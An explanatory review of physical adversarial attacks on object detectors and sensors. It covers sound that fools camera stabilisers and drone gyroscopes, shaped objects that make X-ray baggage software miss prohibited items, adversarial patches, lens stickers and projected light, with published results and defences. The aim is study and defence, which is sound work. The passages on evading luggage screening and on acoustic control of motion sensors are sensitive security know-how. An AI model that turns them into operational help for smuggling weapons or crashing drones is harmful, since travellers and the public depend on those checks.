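# Physical adversarial attacks on computer vision: sound against cameras and adversarial objects in X-ray baggage screening

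## How cameras, X-ray scanners and object detectors work, and what an adversarial attack is

Object detection is the branch of computer vision in which software finds things in a picture, draws a box around each one and names it. Cars use it to find pedestrians and other vehicles in camera images, and security checkpoints use it to find weapons and other banned items in X-ray scans of luggage. The software is nearly always a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that its makers tune using labelled pictures.

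Researchers have known for more than a decade that a small, deliberate change to a picture can make such a network give a wrong answer. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. In much of the early work, researchers changed the stored image file. A physical attack acts earlier, on the scene, the scanned object or the sensor. Because the detector's only input is the grid of numbers from the sensor, anyone who can disturb the sensor, or change what passes in front of it, can change the detector's output without touching the software.

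One line of research uses sound to make a camera produce blurred or shifted pictures. Another puts specially shaped objects into luggage so that X-ray software misses or misreads a prohibited item. Both attacks depend on how the sensor makes its picture.

### The camera

A lens projects the scene onto an image sensor, a chip whose cells convert light into electrical signals. The two common sensor designs are CMOS and CCD. The camera then digitises the signals as pixels. Each cell collects light for a short time, called the exposure. If the camera moves during the exposure, light from a single point in the scene lands on several cells in succession, and the point appears as a streak in the image.

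When a camera of focal length f slides sideways by a distance d, a point at distance u leaves a streak of length fd/u in the image. For a 4 mm lens and an object 10 m away, a slide of 5 mm produces a streak of 2 micrometres, about one pixel on a small sensor. Turning the same camera by a tenth of a degree produces a streak of about 7 micrometres, however far away the object is. Most of the blur from a shaking camera therefore comes from rotation when the scene is distant.

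Image stabilisers exist to cancel this. Ji, Cheng and colleagues, in *Poltergeist* (2021), the main study of sound against stabilised cameras, distinguish three designs:

- Optical stabilisation shifts the lens or the image sensor inside the camera.
- Mechanical stabilisation moves the whole camera the opposite way, as a motorised gimbal does.
- Electronic (or digital) stabilisation leaves the hardware alone and corrects the pixels in software.

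All image stabilisers need an estimate of how the camera is moving, which usually comes from inertial sensors. These are an accelerometer, which measures linear acceleration, and a gyroscope, which measures rotation. Both are chips that hold a tiny mass on springs. When the device moves, the mass lags behind, and the chip measures the displacement as a change in electrical capacitance. The stabiliser then applies the opposite movement.

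A stabiliser that relies only on inertial sensors does not check the measured motion against the picture. A false reading can therefore make it shift the lens while the camera is still, which blurs the picture. Sound near the resonant frequency of the tiny mass inside a sensor can produce such false readings, an effect known as acoustic injection.

### The baggage scanner

A baggage scanner makes an image from the X-rays that pass through a bag. A belt carries the bag through a tunnel, between an X-ray source and a row of X-ray sensors, and the scanner builds the image line by line.

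Every thin slice of material removes a fixed fraction of the rays that reach it. Adding up the slices gives the attenuation law, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, take as the starting point for their work on adversarial objects:

I = I₀ exp(−μx)

Here I₀ is the intensity that enters, I is the intensity that comes out and x is the thickness. The attenuation coefficient μ depends on the material's density, the atomic numbers of its elements and the beam's energy. *X-Ray Mass Attenuation Coefficients* (Hubbell and Seltzer, 1996), on the website of the US standards institute NIST, tabulates μ divided by density for elements 1 to 92 and for 48 compounds and mixtures.

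When a ray crosses several objects, their exponents add. (*CRaFT-XDet* (2026), a paper on a detector for dual-energy scans, writes this as an integral of μ along the ray.) If object A has μx = 0.5 and object B has μx = 1.2, A alone lets 61% of the beam through and B alone lets 30% through. Where they overlap, exp(−1.7), or 18%, of the beam gets through, which is 61% of 30%. The order of the objects doesn't matter, and a single object with μx = 1.7 would produce the same pixel. Unlike in a photograph, where the nearer of two opaque objects hides the other, both objects affect the X-ray image, but the scanner records only the sum of their μx values.

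Overlap also reduces contrast. At the edge of B, X-ray transmission falls from 100% to 30% against an empty background, but only from 61% to 18% behind A.

At a single beam energy, a scanner cannot distinguish a thick piece of a weak absorber from a thin piece of a strong one, so scanners measure at two energies. At the lower energy, photoelectric absorption matters most, and it rises steeply with atomic number. At the higher energy, Compton scattering matters most, and it depends mainly on density. *CRaFT-XDet* states that the photoelectric effect grows with the fourth power of atomic number, while Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the third power in *XSeg*, a large collection of labelled baggage scans. Both are approximations, and the exponent depends partly on whether one measures absorption per atom or per gram.

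Two measurements help because the logarithm of I₀/I is μx, so dividing the low-energy value by the high-energy one cancels the thickness and leaves a ratio that depends only on the material. Suppose the logarithm for A is 0.5 at low energy and 0.4 at high energy, a ratio of 1.25, and for B it is 1.2 and 0.6, a ratio of 2. Doubling the thickness of B gives 2.4 and 1.2, and the ratio is still 2. Real beams contain a spread of energies, so the cancellation is only approximate. If A overlaps the original B, the values add up to 1.7 and 1.0, and the ratio is 1.7, which matches neither material. Gao and colleagues report that colours in real scans distort wherever objects overlap.

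The scanner's software estimates atomic number from the two measurements and gives each pixel a false colour from a fixed table, so that screeners can tell kinds of material apart at a glance. Manufacturers use different tables. Gao and colleagues show images from two public datasets with a greenish cast next to images from a third, in which the luggage has quite different colours.

This affects software too. Bhowmik, Gaus and Breckon (2021), in *On the impact of using X-ray energy response imagery for object detection*, trained four detectors on scans from one machine, using a set of 7,022 images of bottles, laptops, irons and similar items. On that machine, adding the two energy images and the atomic-number image to the false-colour image raised the best score only from 69.3 to 70.0 out of 100 (the score is mean average precision, explained below). They then tested the detectors on laptops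 in scans from two other makers' machines. One detector, trained on false colour alone, scored 77.5 on one machine and 47.6 on the other. Training with the extra images raised those scores to 83.5 and 61.1. The second test had only 107 images, and the machines also differed in resolution and viewing geometry, so colour is not the whole explanation. Still, a detector's accuracy evidently depends in part on the scanner that supplied its training images. An attacker who develops an attack on one machine's images has the same problem when moving it to another machine.

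X-ray images show almost no surface patterns. A printed design is a layer of ink a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, so its μx is close to zero. A layer with μx = 0.001 lets 99.9% of the beam through, and the ink's colour hardly matters. The image still shows material, thickness and outline. Liu and colleagues conclude that the printed patches that fool ordinary cameras are useless here and that an attack has to work through shape. The lack of texture also makes objects harder to detect when there is no attack. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025), which compares ten detectors on six datasets, lists it among the main obstacles, along with clutter and overlap.

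Scanning a bag from more angles reduces the overlap problem. A single-view scanner sends rays through the bag from one direction to produce a flat image. A dual-view scanner adds an image from another direction, in which objects that overlapped in the first image often appear side by side. A computed tomography (CT) scanner measures from many angles and calculates the attenuation at each point in the bag, which gives a 3D volume instead of a sum along each ray. Cani and colleagues note that CT is slower and much more expensive, and that the vast majority of X-ray screening equipment in use still produces flat, single-view images, usually at more than one energy.

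### Boxes, thresholds and scores

The detector's output has the same form whatever the sensor. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network produces a large, fixed number of candidate boxes for each image. Each box has four coordinates, a probability for every possible label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A step called non-maximum suppression deletes duplicate boxes. The system then discards every box whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold and passes the rest to the operator or the car's software.

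Researchers score an object detector by comparing its predicted boxes with boxes that people drew by hand. The score, called intersection over union, is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the prediction is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives a score of 0.67. If the prediction is 40 pixels off, the score falls to 6,000 over 14,000, or 0.43, which is below the usual pass mark of 0.5.

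A false alarm is a box that fits no object of its label, and a miss is an object without a fitting box of the right label. Precision is the share of boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the best threshold depends on the job. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for British mammals, gives 0.62 as the best balance for that model but suggests 0.75 to 0.85 for users who cannot tolerate false alarms. *RipBench* (2026), a test for software that spots dangerous currents off beaches, picks the threshold with a score that gives recall more weight than precision.

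A confidence score of 0.9 does not mean that a detection has a 90% chance of being right. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites evidence that neural detectors are badly calibrated even on familiar kinds of image. An object that the detector misses altogether gets no score, so the output contains no sign of the miss.

Most papers summarise all this in one number, mean average precision (mAP). *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes the calculation, which first sorts all boxes of one label, across all test images, from most to least confident. It then computes precision and recall at each step down the list, plots precision against recall, and smooths the curve so that precision never rises as recall grows. The area under the curve is the label's average precision, and mAP is the mean over all labels. Here it runs from 0 to 100. Papers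 write mAP50 when a box counts at an overlap of at least 0.5, and mAP50:95 when they average over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

mAP covers every threshold, but a working system has to use one. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), the model with the best mAP was not the best at the fixed threshold. Another model ranked its boxes well and found 97% of the apples, but at that threshold it also produced 5,061 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its boxes were right.

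For attacks the gap is wider still. Imagine ten bags, each with one knife, and a detector that marks all ten with confidence 0.9 and raises no false alarms. The checkpoint shows its staff every box with a confidence of 0.5 or more. Five different attacks might then do the following:

| What the attack does | Average precision for "knife" | Knives with no box on screen |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 0 |
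| Five knives get no box | 50 | 5 |
| Ten false "knife" boxes appear, with confidence 0.95 | 50 | 0 |
| Five knives get a box with the wrong label | 50 | 0 |
| All ten boxes slip sideways, to an overlap of 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.4 on all ten | 100 | 10 |

With the ten false boxes at the top of the list, precision never rises above 10 in 20, so the score is 50. The slipped boxes reduce the score to zero, although a screener would still see a box over most of each knife. In the last row, the score stays perfect even though every knife goes unmarked, because average precision depends only on the order of the boxes, which has not changed.

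Whether mAP falls or holds steady, it is therefore weak evidence about how many weapons a detector misses. Bolya and colleagues built their toolbox to show which errors lower mAP. It sorts errors into six types: wrong label, badly placed box, both at once, duplicate box, box on empty background, and object missed altogether. It then corrects one type at a time and records how much mAP rises. *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025), which applies the toolbox to underwater images, explains that a wrong label or a badly placed box counts as both a false alarm and a miss, because the box is wrong and the real object still has no match. For a checkpoint, recall at a stated threshold is more useful than mAP, preferably with a separate count of items that got no box at all.

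### Adversarial examples

Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a survey of 94 attacks, give the standard definition. For an image x and a model f, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The attacker looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The bars denote the size of that change, which can be measured as the number of changed pixels or the largest change to any one pixel, for example. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

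Researchers still disagree about why small changes have such large effects. One explanation in the survey is that the changes add up. A simple model multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results, so changing every pixel slightly in the direction of its weight changes the total a lot. In the survey's example, changing each pixel by 0.5 raises the probability of a label from 12% to 82%. With weights of plus or minus one, this takes only seven pixels, and a real image has hundreds of thousands. A competing explanation is that the training data leave out too many features of the things to be recognised.

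In a physical attack, the attacker chooses a sound or an object, and the camera or scanner turns it into the pixel changes δ. This allows far fewer changes than editing each pixel directly. Sound that disrupts a camera's stabiliser, for example, can smear or shift the picture but cannot change just one corner of it. The changes need not be small. Anyone who examines the image can see the blur or the extra object in the suitcase, so the practical limit is what people nearby would find odd.

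Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and can calculate which change would harm its performance most. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the model's internals. Some black-box attackers can submit images, read the resulting labels and confidence scores, then adjust and try again. Others use a transfer attack, in which they design the attack on a surrogate (their own model for the same task) and hope it also works on the target. Guesmi and colleagues call this "grey-box", while Liu and colleagues call it "black-box". The second term is more natural here because the attacker doesn't know the target's internals.

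The term "black-box" can make an attacker seem to know less than they do. In Ji and colleagues' attack, the term applies only to the software. They assume the attacker doesn't know the detector's design, but does get its labels and confidence scores and can take apart a camera of the same model as the target's. A passenger at a checkpoint would not normally receive confidence scores, so a transfer attack is more realistic there.

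Ji and colleagues name three kinds of attack, according to their result. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there, a creating attack makes it mark one that isn't, and an altering attack makes it give a real object the wrong label. Before trying any sound, they applied an image editor's ordinary motion-blur filters to road pictures and ran YOLO V3, a widely used detector, on the output. Slight horizontal blur lowered its confidence in one car from 0.997 to 0.919, and medium blur made it miss the car. In an area where the detector had marked nothing, slight blur made it report a "person" at 0.902 and heavy blur a "car" at 0.851. Slight vertical blur made it label another car a "bus" at 0.99. These examples were hand-picked from randomly chosen blur settings, so they show that blur alone can cause all three errors, but not how often it does.

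In luggage screening, these three outcomes have very different consequences. If an attack hides a knife, the detector draws no box around it. A knife mislabeled as scissors still has a box and may well lead to a search. If the detector reports a knife that isn't there, whoever opens the bag wastes their time. Liu and colleagues mainly study untargeted attacks, which succeed if the detector gives the item any label but the right one. They treat making the item vanish into the background as a separate and harder goal, so the success rate of untargeted attacks doesn't show how often an attacker could make an item vanish.

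## Printed patterns, lens stickers and projected light: physical attacks on cameras from 2016

Until 2016, nobody knew whether attacks that make small changes to pixels would work through a camera. Many of these attacks changed each pixel by only a few brightness levels out of 256, and printing, lighting, distance and viewing angle can easily change a pixel by more than that.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tried it with an office printer and a phone. Their target was a classifier, a network that gives a whole picture one label and draws no boxes. It had learned from ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photographs. The simplest of their three ways of altering a picture, the "fast" method, is

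X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇J)

Here X is the picture and J measures the network's error on the correct label. The gradient ∇J gives the direction (brighter or darker) that increases the error for each pixel, and the method changes every pixel in that direction by the same amount ε. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. The "least-likely class" method also takes small steps, but towards the label that the network gives the lowest probability. In the printing tests ε was at most 16 brightness levels, which people see as faint noise or not at all.

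For each method and strength, the researchers printed 102 randomly chosen pictures in original and altered form. They photographed the sheets by hand in ordinary indoor light and cropped the pictures automatically. With ε at 16, the classifier gave the right label to these shares of the pictures (each row has its own random sample, so the clean scores differ):

| Method | Clean picture, photographed | Altered picture, as a file | Altered picture, photographed |
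|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least-likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

Printing and photographing the images did not weaken the fast method. The least-likely class method had fooled the classifier on nearly every digital file, but its printed images lowered accuracy by only 11 points. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step methods produce finer patterns, which the camera destroys. They also simulated distortions one at a time and found that blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more attacks than changes in brightness or contrast did.

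Another test used only pictures on which the attack had worked with high confidence as a file. For the fast method, accuracy on the photographs then fell to 5.1%. For the least-likely class method it was 87.5%, against 95.8% for clean pictures, so an attack that had worked on the files had little effect in print.

Faint patterns can survive printing and photography if the attacker accounts for the resulting distortion. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment on six pictures with that distortion built into the calculation. Printing was the main obstacle. Accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases, although the same attacks did poorly on the original files.

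In the 2016 test the phone pointed almost straight at the page, and the attacker knew everything about the classifier. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the printed pictures seemed to work only with small variations in lighting, distance and angle. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) recounts an earlier, stronger claim by some researchers that such attacks posed no threat to self-driving cars, because the view changes constantly as the car moves.

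### Designing for many views at once

In 2017, Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labeled as a rifle from many angles. To make the attack work as the view changed, they used a method called expectation over transformation, which simulates many viewing conditions and looks for the pattern that works best on average across them.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a variant of it to make a printed sticker that works in any scene. The patch p̂ is the solution of

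p̂ = argmax_p E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

A(p, x, l, t) is the picture x with the patch p rotated and scaled (the transformation t) and pasted at location l. Pr is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label ŷ, and E is the average over random pictures, locations and transformations. The logarithm drops steeply as a probability nears zero, so failing in any one view greatly lowers a patch's average. Suppose one pattern reaches a probability of 0.99 upright but 0.01 when tilted, and another reaches 0.6 both ways. Their average logarithms are about −2.3 and −0.5, so the second pattern scores higher in the optimisation.

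In the researchers' demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker beside the banana, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also designed patches using four classifiers and tested them on a fifth, pasting them digitally into 400 pictures at each patch size. These patches had to be larger to work reliably, but still did far better than a pasted photograph of a real toaster. The printed sticker had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

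Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier has to choose one label for a scene containing several objects, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. They expected an object detector to mark an extra toaster without changing its other detections. To hide an object from a detector, an attacker must instead optimise the patch to lower the detector's confidence in the object that carries it.

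In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier gave the label they had chosen in all of the laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. This addressed the objection about moving cars, but only for a classifier. A car's detector has to find the sign in a full street scene, and it can use pixels outside the sign's box to label it. Within months, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that ordinary detectors still recognised the altered signs rather well. About two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) presented physical objects that did fool them, though every successful example needed large, visible changes.

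### Stickers and light on the lens

A patch has to go on or near the thing that the attacker wants the software to misread. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, altered the camera instead. They covered the lens with a mostly transparent sticker printed with small dots. A dot on the lens is far out of focus, so it appears as a large, faint smudge, and each pixel under it becomes

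(1 − α) · old value + α · dot colour

where α is the smudge's opacity at that point. With α at 0.25, a pixel of brightness 200 under a dot of brightness 40 becomes 160. Smudges cannot reproduce the fine patterns of most digital attacks, which leaves the attacker few choices. The researchers first photographed scenes with and without single printed dots to learn what a real dot does. They then let the computer choose only the dots' positions and colours, so that every design it considered was printable.

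The sticker puts the same smudges on every picture, so it has to work for all views of the target object. One sticker made the classifier mistake a keyboard for a computer mouse from most distances and angles. Li and colleagues report an overall targeted success rate of 49.6%. In real video with a printed sticker, the average was 52% over five pairs of true and false labels, and the classifier was right only 27% of the time. Simulated stickers against street signs averaged 33% over 50 randomly chosen false labels, and the best one cut accuracy from 64% to 18%. The average over random labels is a better guide to what an attacker could expect when the false label matters. The attacker also needs full knowledge of the classifier and access to the camera for long enough to apply a sticker.

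Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, used projected light to attack cameras without touching them. Bright light that enters a lens reflects between the glass surfaces and produces "ghosts", the polygons often seen in photographs taken towards the sun. If the light comes from a projector, the ghost can contain a picture. The ghost appears away from the light source in the image, so the projector does not have to stand in front of the object that the attacker wants to alter. Automatic exposure darkens the whole scene in response to the bright light, which makes the ghost stand out more.

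The researchers considered attackers with two levels of knowledge. A "camera-aware" attacker owns a camera of the same type and can measure where ghosts appear and how their colours change. A "system-aware" attacker also knows the classifier's full design and can optimise the projected pattern against it. Neither attacker sees the target camera's pictures, but both must be able to track the camera and aim at it. In tests with three cameras, indoors and outdoors, the success rate reached 100% at short range and dropped sharply with distance. By the researchers' formula, the number of projector pixels that fit into a ghost falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the detail.

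Attackers can also use light to exploit the way a sensor reads out an image. Many CMOS sensors read one row of pixels at a time (a rolling shutter), so a rapidly flickering lamp can leave stripes across the image. Electromagnetic interference can put false data into a sensor's signal without any light.

### Road signs in commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign reader. The most thorough follow-up, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), suggests that such successes are exceptions. The team tested published hiding attacks on four car models from leading brands in the US. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the attacks on surrogate models. Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car,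 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unknown models. On the original surrogate models, the reproduced attacks did about as well as the published ones or better, so poor reproduction doesn't explain the gap.

One likely reason is that the software in these cars keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed that spot. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while one who wants to create a false sign needs to succeed only once. If each attempt works independently with probability p, the chance of success over n attempts is pⁿ for hiding and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for creating. Over 20 frames, an attack that hides a sign in 90% of frames would hide it throughout only 12% of the time, while one that creates a false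 sign in 10% of frames would get at least one detection 88% of the time. Real video frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the asymmetry. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with the memory included, the success rates of some attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

### Patches against current detectors

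Outside the car, an attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the detector. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, tested 23 published attacks in a driving simulator, with exactly the same weather, light and camera position for each one. Across 48 detectors, average recall fell by up to 50% for vehicles and by less than 20% for people. Lian and colleagues attribute the difference to design, because many vehicle attacks cover the whole body and account for its 3D shape, while attacks on person detection mostly use flat patches. Most attacks worked poorly against the newest detectors in the test. But they used the patterns as published, and most of those patterns predate the detectors, so the result is weak evidence of how well a patch designed for a new detector would work.

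In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker full knowledge, and the detectors did much worse. They designed 94 patches against 11 detectors and pasted them into pictures of people. Without a defence, average precision for "person" was 30.7, and only 4.6 for one transformer-based detector (a newer design than the convolutional networks in most of the others). Printed patches were still effective, but less so from far away, with average precision rising from 60 close up to 85 at nine metres.

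Newer detectors seem to resist attacks designed on another model. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest attack they compared cut the mAP of DINO, a modern transformer-based detector, by 15% to 40%, and that of the other six detectors by 67% to 99%. The study covers only digital changes to the whole image, not patches or physical attacks, so it is indirect evidence here. In a result similar to findings from 2016, one attack reduced a detector's mAP to 13, but just resizing the altered pictures to their original dimensions brought it back to 67.

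*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches optimised on two detectors at once also weaken detectors that were not used to design them, and that the effect persists when the patches are printed. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) covers detectors and vision-language models (networks that process both pictures and text). It uses "physical" to describe the type of threat, but adds every patch digitally.

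Most of the defences that Zheng and colleagues compared try to find the patch and blank it out before the detector runs. The best one raised average precision from 30.7 to 76.5. Natural-looking patches, such as ones resembling a dog or a cartoon, mostly got past the defences, but they were much weaker attacks to begin with. An attacker who knows the defence can often design around it, for example by using a smoother patch to evade software that looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. PAD, the defence that held up best against such attackers, took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too long for a moving car. It also sometimes mistook people for patches in tests with printed patches.

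Another defence compares the outputs of two models on the same scene. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a printed stop sign fooled a test car's detector at 25 and 20 metres. A second network, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign, and the system raised an alarm because the two outputs differed. But the attacker had optimised the sign against the detector alone, so the road test doesn't show what happens when someone targets both networks.

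Adversarial training changes the detector itself by training it on attacked examples. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a defence of this general type for aerial images. In one test, with a printed patch on a car roof, an undefended detector gave the car a confidence score of 0.01, and the defended detector gave it 0.75. The attacker had the original model and its training data but did not design the patch against the defended version.

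Such training may teach the detector that the pattern itself means "person" if the patterns in the training pictures always appear on people. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing*, found that after one standard form of adversarial training, the false-alarm rate on patterns with nobody there was 46.9%. Their method trains the detector to treat a person wearing a pattern like the same person in ordinary clothes, and to distinguish both from the pattern alone. This cut the rate to 7.3%. Average precision under attack was 82.3 on computer-rendered street scenes, 11.1 points above the best competing defence. In physical tests, the false-alarm rate was 1.8% and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.6%.

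## Sound against motion sensors, 2015 to 2018

Patches, lens stickers and projectors change the light that reaches a camera, whereas sound acts on the accelerometer or gyroscope. Researchers spent several years finding out how far sound could control these sensors, mostly in drones, phones and other consumer devices, before anyone used it to blur a stabilised camera's pictures.

### Why a motion sensor responds to sound

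If an accelerometer's mass is m and its springs have stiffness k, an acceleration a displaces the mass by d = ma/k. If something nudges the mass and lets go, it swings at its natural frequency:

f₀ = (1/2π) √(k/m)

A sound wave pushes the mass back and forth at the frequency of the tone. Most tones barely move it, but a tone close to f₀ causes resonance, in which each push arrives in step with the swing and adds to it until friction removes as much energy in each cycle as the sound supplies. In a sensor with little friction, the mass may move 50 times as far as it would under a steady push of the same strength. The electronics measure only the displacement, so they register movement caused by sound as acceleration.

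Stiffening the springs raises f₀ but makes the sensor less sensitive. Combining the two formulas gives d = a/(2πf₀)², so doubling f₀ cuts the displacement to a quarter.

A gyroscope chip keeps a mass vibrating at a fixed drive frequency. When the chip turns, the Coriolis force (the sideways force on anything that moves within a rotating object) also makes the mass vibrate sideways, in proportion to the rate of turn. To recover that rate, the electronics multiply the sideways signal by a copy of the drive signal and smooth the result. Sound near the drive frequency also pushes the mass sideways. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Sonic Gun to Smart Devices*, show that the multiplication turns such a tone into a wave at the difference between the two frequencies. A tone 2 Hz above the drive frequency looks like a rotation that swings back and forth twice a second. Jeong, Kim and colleagues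 (2023), in *Un-Rocking Drones*, measured the effect in six sensor models. Ultrasonic tones produced false rotations that oscillated at 0.9 to 206 Hz and peaked at 23 to 144 degrees per second.

### How a fast tone becomes a slow signal

Sampling can also make a fast signal appear slower. The chip's analogue-to-digital converter reads the signal at a sampling rate of fs times a second. According to *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018), this rate is usually in the tens or hundreds per second, while accelerometers typically resonate at several thousand hertz and gyroscopes at more than 19,000. The mass therefore swings back and forth many times between samples.

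Suppose the sound produces the signal

s(t) = A sin(2πft + φ)

where A is its size and φ its starting phase. Sample number j comes at time t = j/fs. Now write the tone's frequency as f = n·fs + ε, where n·fs is the multiple of the sampling rate nearest to f, and ε is the remainder. The sample is then

s_j = A sin(2πnj + 2πεj/fs + φ) = A sin(2πεj/fs + φ)

The term 2πnj disappears because it is a whole number of turns. The samples are therefore identical to those of a tone of frequency ε, an effect engineers call aliasing.

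If a hypothetical sensor samples 100 times a second and the tone is 5,003 Hz, the nearest multiple of the sampling rate is 5,000 Hz, so ε is 3 Hz. The mass swings 50.03 times between samples, but the samples capture only the extra 0.03 of a swing. The output is a smooth wave that repeats three times a second, as if someone were rocking the device by hand. With a tone of 4,997 Hz, ε is −3 Hz and the same wave runs backwards.

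At exactly 5,000 Hz, ε is zero and the sensor samples the mass at the same point of every swing, so the output is a constant, A sin φ. If A is 2 units, the sensor reads a steady 2 when the samples fall on the peaks, 1 when φ is 30 degrees, and 0 when they fall on the zero crossings. An attacker who could hold this offset could make a motionless device appear to accelerate or turn steadily.

A constant offset is difficult to hold because real sampling rates drift. If the invented sensor speeds up from 100 to 100.01 samples a second, the nearest multiple of its sampling rate moves from 5,000 to 5,000.5 Hz, and the offset becomes a wave that reverses every second. Tu and colleagues prove that for a tone near the nth multiple of the sampling rate, a drift of Δ in that rate shifts the output frequency by −nΔ. The same drift therefore causes a larger shift when the tone is higher.

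### Drones in 2015

Engineers knew that loud noise made gyroscopes less accurate, but they treated it as a performance problem. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit the effect. They played single tones of up to 30 kHz at 15 gyroscope models from a speaker 10 cm away. Seven resonated, and the scatter in their readings grew up to 31-fold even though the chips were still. Five of the other eight have resonant frequencies listed on their datasheets that the tests did not find, possibly because the steps between tones were too large, so a chip that passed was not necessarily immune.

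The team then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and fixed a small speaker to each. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software did not check the gyroscope's readings, so the false readings made the rotor commands swing between minimum and maximum. The other drone flew normally because sound disturbed only its heading axis, and a magnetometer (an electronic compass) also measured the heading.

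Son and colleagues calculated that their speaker could bring down the first drone from about 17 cm and that a far more powerful commercial loudspeaker could do so from about 38 m, but they did not test the longer distance. In their experiment, sound crashed a drone that had the speaker mounted on its frame. The attacker cannot control where the drone goes.

Jeong and colleagues later found that resonance alone often isn't enough to crash a drone. In simulations with perfectly regular sampling, the drone usually kept hovering, because its software removed everything above 30 Hz and its controls responded only to signals below about 5 Hz. With real flight-control hardware in the loop, it crashed every time. The difference was sampling jitter, small irregularities in the time between samples. A timing error of 100 microseconds is trivial for the drone's own movements, which take at least a fifth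 of a second per cycle, but it is about half a cycle of a 5,100 Hz tone, enough to turn a peak into a trough. Jitter therefore scatters the false signal across many frequencies, including those that steer the drone. When the researchers put false readings into a real drone's software, the drone crashed with jitter and did not crash without it.

### From disruption to control

In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues set out to control an accelerometer's readings. They tested two units of each of 20 models from five manufacturers and found two separate weaknesses in the electronics between the sensing mass and the digital output.

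One weakness is a low-pass filter that should remove fast signals before they reach the converter but lets too much of the resonant tone through. The attacker can then use aliasing to produce a nearly constant offset, and vary the tone's loudness or phase to shape the output. Trippel and colleagues call this output biasing. It worked on 15 of the 20 models.

The other flaw is an amplifier with too small a range. Suppose it can handle signals from −1 to +2 units and resonance produces a swing from −3 to +3. The amplifier cuts off more of the lower half than of the upper half, so the average rises above zero. Even a good low-pass filter passes that average because it changes slowly. The attacker can then raise or lower the reading by changing the tone's loudness, whatever the sampling rate. Trippel and colleagues call this output control, and 13 models were vulnerable to it.

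Only three of the 20 models, all automotive sensors from Murata, showed neither weakness. Most of the unaffected sensors were larger than the others. The two copies of each model behaved identically, so an attacker could study a purchased chip before attacking someone else's.

To demonstrate control, the researchers made the plotted acceleration of a motionless sensor spell "WALNUT". With output biasing, they could sustain this for only one or two seconds on digital sensors, which sampled irregularly, but for tens of seconds on analogue sensors with an accurate external converter. Output control did not have this time limit.

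They also attacked two finished products. Sound made a motionless Fitbit tracker count 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes. A sound file played through a phone's own speaker changed the phone's accelerometer readings, which made an app that steered a toy car by tilt drive the car forwards and backwards. Putting a chip inside a phone changed its resonant frequency only slightly, but the size of the false acceleration varied. In one phone it was as large as with the bare chip, and in another it was about a fifth of that.

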